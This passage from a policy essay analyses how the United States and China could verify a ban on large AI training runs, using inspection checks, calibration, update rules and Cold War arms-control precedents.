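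At first, the fallback would affect China far more than the United States. Researchers have tested their methods on Nvidia chips, so a strict technical body might approve many American sites and order most Ascend sites to shut down. Beijing could reply that its chips hadn't failed any test because nobody had yet tried to test them. It could also block the order, because the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. The fallback is therefore useful only if both states have agreed in advance on the conditions for using it.

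A milder rule, which might be easier to accept, would let each state keep unverified chips running in isolated groups of up to 5,000 H100-equivalents, with only slow connections between groups. One group would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP on its own at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, which leaves time for calibration. The two governments could also calibrate their instruments before the ban took effect, so that fewer chips would need the fallback.

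### What three imperfect checks add up to

Suppose a developer secretly trains a forbidden model at a declared Ascend site. Inspectors have three ways of noticing. Energy accounting misses such a run 50% of the time, software that looks for training's power pattern misses it 40% of the time, and taps between supernodes miss it 30% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three miss the run is:

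0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%

If the checks fail for the same reason, the figure can be as high as 30%, because the other two checks may fail whenever the best one does.

Most real cases would lie in between. Suppose there is some chance that the inspected state has a trick that defeats all three checks, and that they otherwise fail independently. If each check's own miss rate stays the same, the results are:

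| Chance of a trick that defeats all three | Chance that the run goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 30% | 30% |

If the chance of such a trick is 10%, a fourth instrument that misses half of all violations and is vulnerable to the same trick would lower the overall chance of missing a violation only from 13% to 11%. A weaker source that the trick couldn't affect, such as interviews that miss 70% of violations, would lower it to 9%. So once inspectors have a few instruments, they may gain more from a weaker check of a different kind than from another instrument.

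One likely cause of shared errors is calibrating the checks with information from the inspected state. If Huawei supplied the energy use, maximum utilisation and normal traffic patterns of its chips, one set of false figures could make all three checks inaccurate. Secret training during the reference recordings could have the same effect, which is another reason for inspectors to measure Ascend servers in their own country.

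Checks can also fail together because of where they are installed. Every meter and tap at declared sites will miss a run at an undeclared one, and re-running declared work can't reveal that run either. The multiplication is valid only for checks that could catch the same violation.

Adding checks also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent checks wrongly raises an alarm in 5% of inspections, at least one false alarm will occur in 14% of inspections. Requiring two alarms before acting would cut this to 0.7%, but 35% of real violations would go undetected. A better rule would let one alarm trigger questions and require two before anyone restricts the site.

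### New chips and software versions

The draft by Scher and colleagues would avoid many updates by banning research into faster or more efficient AI chips. An agreement that limited only training runs would let that research continue, so inspectors would have to keep up with its results.

Software changes most often. Nvidia released ten versions of CUDA between December 2022 and August 2025, or one every three to four months. If recalibration took two months each time and every site updated immediately, inspectors would be using outdated measurements at least half the time. To avoid this, the agreement could require 30 days' notice of a major version and have sites keep using the old one until inspectors had measured the new one. Meanwhile, developers could test the new version on up to 10,000 H100-equivalents. If they used all of these for a forbidden run, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit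 numbers, they could do only about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days, a tenth of the limit.

An operator could install an urgent security fix at once and report it the same day. Inspectors could then repeat a short standard calculation to see whether the chip's speed or energy use had changed. The agreement would need to define urgent fixes narrowly, or operators might label ordinary updates as urgent.

New chip types need more notice, perhaps six months, along with sample servers for the other side to test. Until the tests were complete, each new chip could count at its maker's advertised speed. But an inspecting state might prolong the tests to hold back a rival's new chip, and an inspected state might delay them to keep inspectors uncertain. The X-ray machine at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk took nearly 21 months to get working. The agreement should therefore set a deadline for the tests and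 the consequences of missing it. The chip could enter general use at its advertised speed if the inspecting state caused the delay, but would stay restricted if the inspected state did.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

Even well-calibrated instruments would sometimes give readings that nobody could explain. In December 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss such cases under the SALT I accords. Each country sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. The commission had no independent judge and could not punish anyone.

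The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) records that the commission had completed 15 sessions by September 1979. The commission also wrote the detailed procedures for dismantling weapons. Its proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, told the senators that privacy had made the exchanges candid and contributed substantially to the commission's success.

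In 1973 the United States began detecting a radar signal during Soviet missile tests. It resembled the signal of the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence system. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited testing air-defence radars against long-range missiles, because a country could use such tests to build a hidden missile defence. According to a Pentagon account that Connor (1976) passed on within the White House in *SALT Compliance*, American analysts were reasonably confident by early 1975 that the radar was an SA-5 tracking missiles in flight, and the American side raised the matter in the commission that February. Soviet officials replied that the radar was only taking measurements for the test range, which the treaty allowed.

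American sensors did not detect the activity after late February. In late April the United States said it considered the matter closed, assuming that both sides now agreed such use would be inconsistent with the treaty, and the Soviet side also called the issue settled. The Americans never established what the radar had been for, but the activity had stopped and the Soviet Union had not had to admit anything. In 1978 the two countries agreed in the commission on a clearer definition of the forbidden tests.

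The commission also dealt with missed deadlines. In March 1976 the Soviet Union admitted it was late in dismantling old missile launchers and agreed not to begin sea trials of more new missile submarines until it had caught up. Small problems continued. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* counted 67 launchers due for complete dismantling by early October 1976. At least 39 were fully dismantled, and work at another 20 was essentially complete, though some equipment remained.

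The commission failed to settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union described as a space-tracking station. The United States raised it there in autumn 1983. In 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop construction if the United States gave up modernising its own radars in Greenland and Britain, but the United States refused. The Soviet Union halted construction in 1987 and agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar, a month before its foreign minister publicly admitted the violation.

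Politics partly explains the failure. Everard notes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration, in its first term, heavily played down the commission's role, while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder. The violation was also harder to undo. The Soviet Union could quietly stop using an SA-5 radar in tests, but the Krasnoyarsk radar's location violated the treaty, so the only remedy was to demolish it.

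Some critics already thought the commission was too trusting in the 1970s. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argues that the ambiguities in SALT I were deliberate, because they protected weapons the Soviet Union was developing or would soon test. On that view, a commission that accepts any plausible explanation rewards the side that kept the rule vague. The Soviet Union had rejected a numerical definition of a "heavy" missile, and it then deployed the SS-19, which was about 50% larger than the missile it replaced, without breaking the agreement.

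### An unexplained power reading

Suppose a Chinese site with 100,000 Ascend 910Cs uses more electricity than its declared work should require, with a surplus equal to 20% of its capacity. American inspectors ask why. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, China would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days. The operator says that a new compiler uses more energy for the same work.

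Inspectors can test that claim by choosing several racks, running the same calculation with the old and new compilers, and comparing the energy used. If the compiler explains the whole surplus, they update their figures and close the case. If it explains only a quarter, work equivalent to 15,000 chips remains unexplained. At 30% utilisation, those chips would need about 320 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a forbidden run would advance by only 3% during a ten-day inquiry. But six sites with the same surplus, working together, could finish the run in 54 days. Well over a year passed before the Americans raised the SA-5 question, which then took about ten weeks to settle.

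A pause during the inquiry would therefore work better than a long argument about the cause. If the question was still open after ten days, the operator could switch off 15,000 chips and keep the rest running. This would resemble the Soviet promise to postpone its submarine trials. The pause would let an innocent operator cooperate without admitting a violation, and stop a guilty one from finishing the run. The agreement could let the operator choose which chips to switch off, provided inspectors could confirm the drop in power use.

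The two states should also avoid rules that require proof of intent. The Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted partly because the Soviet Union could always claim that the radar had a permitted purpose. Scher and colleagues treat any unauthorised AI development above their limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owner says it is for. A training agreement could similarly treat any surplus above a certain size as prohibited until the operator explains it.

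Small alarms would have to be handled routinely. If instruments tested 50 sites once a day and each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, there would be about 180 false alarms a year. Resident engineers from both countries could resolve most of them and send only persistent cases to a consultative commission. If every alarm became a public accusation, governments might soon ignore the alarms or stop cooperating.

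There would still be nobody to decide the hardest cases. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires the United States and China to agree before a challenge inspection can take place or a violation can be declared. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The equivalent for two countries would be to proceed unless both objected. Each country would then have to accept inspections it disliked, so the agreement would probably need to limit how many could take place each year. The draft already sets a limit of 20 in each country.

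### What to attempt first

The feasibility of verification depends heavily on what the states want to verify. Harack and colleagues conclude that many AI agreements could be verifiable with existing technology, but their list of these does not include a limit on training. They rate five kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | If implemented in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Verifiable | Verifiable |
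| Sharing knowledge or chips | Verifiable, if the giver tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | Not verifiable | Perhaps |
| Regulating computations in data centres | Not verifiable | Verifiable |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

They reach the fourth rating under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss, and that inspectors may have to check military computing without seeing its secrets. They are optimistic about what engineers could achieve, but no government has yet announced a programme on the scale they describe.

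Their results would favour starting with shared projects, which could include research on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes a similarly gradual approach. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November, and its 12 authors include Chinese and Western scholars. It first turns broad aims into specific, checkable claims, then discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches.

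On a natural reading of those terms, the training ban would need all three. Visits and audits are a form of oversight, hashes of training records offer a kind of proof, and meters and network taps are part of the infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. They don't claim that the two countries could verify an ambitious treaty now.

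Some Chinese researchers also want evidence that outsiders can check. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in August 2026, Dong calls for rigorous tests of a model's dangerous capabilities before release. After release, records that reveal tampering could show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that parties other than the developer could also hold these records, and that cryptography can prove an event happened without revealing the model or its data. But Dong doesn't expect verification to remove politics from technology. Another CISS commentary urges both governments to move quickly and argues that leading developers in the two countries increasingly agree on safety, despite growing strategic mistrust.

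Several American proposals start with less than a verified agreement. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, favours "AI safety in parallel" and describes it as modest and pragmatic. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* suggests that leaders could announce a restraint each side already considers wise for its own reasons. Diplomats would negotiate the timing but not compliance. This approach avoids the need for inspections, but it would be a weak basis for a training ban between rivals. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the related point that companies' self-reporting doesn't replace external checks.

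Some doubt that either country would grant enough access. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that concerns about intent, access, security and relative advantage could undermine the official dialogue. Kimmel recalls in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances, and cites a Chinese state media claim that Washington confuses AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Inspectors who asked for details of Huawei's factories would reinforce that suspicion as long as American export controls remained in force.

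*Local detours on a narrow path* questions whether Chinese regulators always have the independence, power or incentives to uphold national law, let alone a treaty. But it also notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities in China alongside Chinese bodies that belong to Party-led ministries. This precedent shows that China can admit foreign inspectors without having an independent regulator, although its civilian reactors are much less sensitive than its most advanced AI data centres.

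The problem of secrecy has a partial technical solution. An article in Lawfare describes methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another party without revealing the data. An inspector could learn only that a training run stayed below the limit. The inspector would still need evidence that the private data described the real run, so these methods would have to be combined with network taps or some other record of what the chips did.

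Enforcement is a harder problem. In "After Detection—What?" (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that catching a violation achieves little if the other side does nothing about it. Scher and colleagues would allow sanctions first and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. Between two nuclear powers, the threat of strikes may not be credible, and carrying it out could be more dangerous than the violation. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that don't depend on trust. If one side breaks a training ban, the most credible response may be for the other side to stop observing it too. That prospect deters cheating only if inspectors would find the violation before it gives the cheater a decisive lead.

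Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They sketch a slower path that starts with public commitments and research, moves on to confidential lists of data centres and advance notice of large training runs, and reaches binding limits only after both sides have tested the checks. Some of this could fit into the current dialogue, which IFP, an American think tank, recommends using to prepare verification measures.

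IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body with technical officials, industry representatives and a procedure for reviewing incidents together. Such a body would be useful even without a treaty, and it could later take on a role like the Standing Consultative Commission's. The two countries could begin joint calibration runs under it. Starting there would be less risky than starting with access to their most advanced data centres, and they would learn whether they could resolve a disputed reading before a training ban depended on it.
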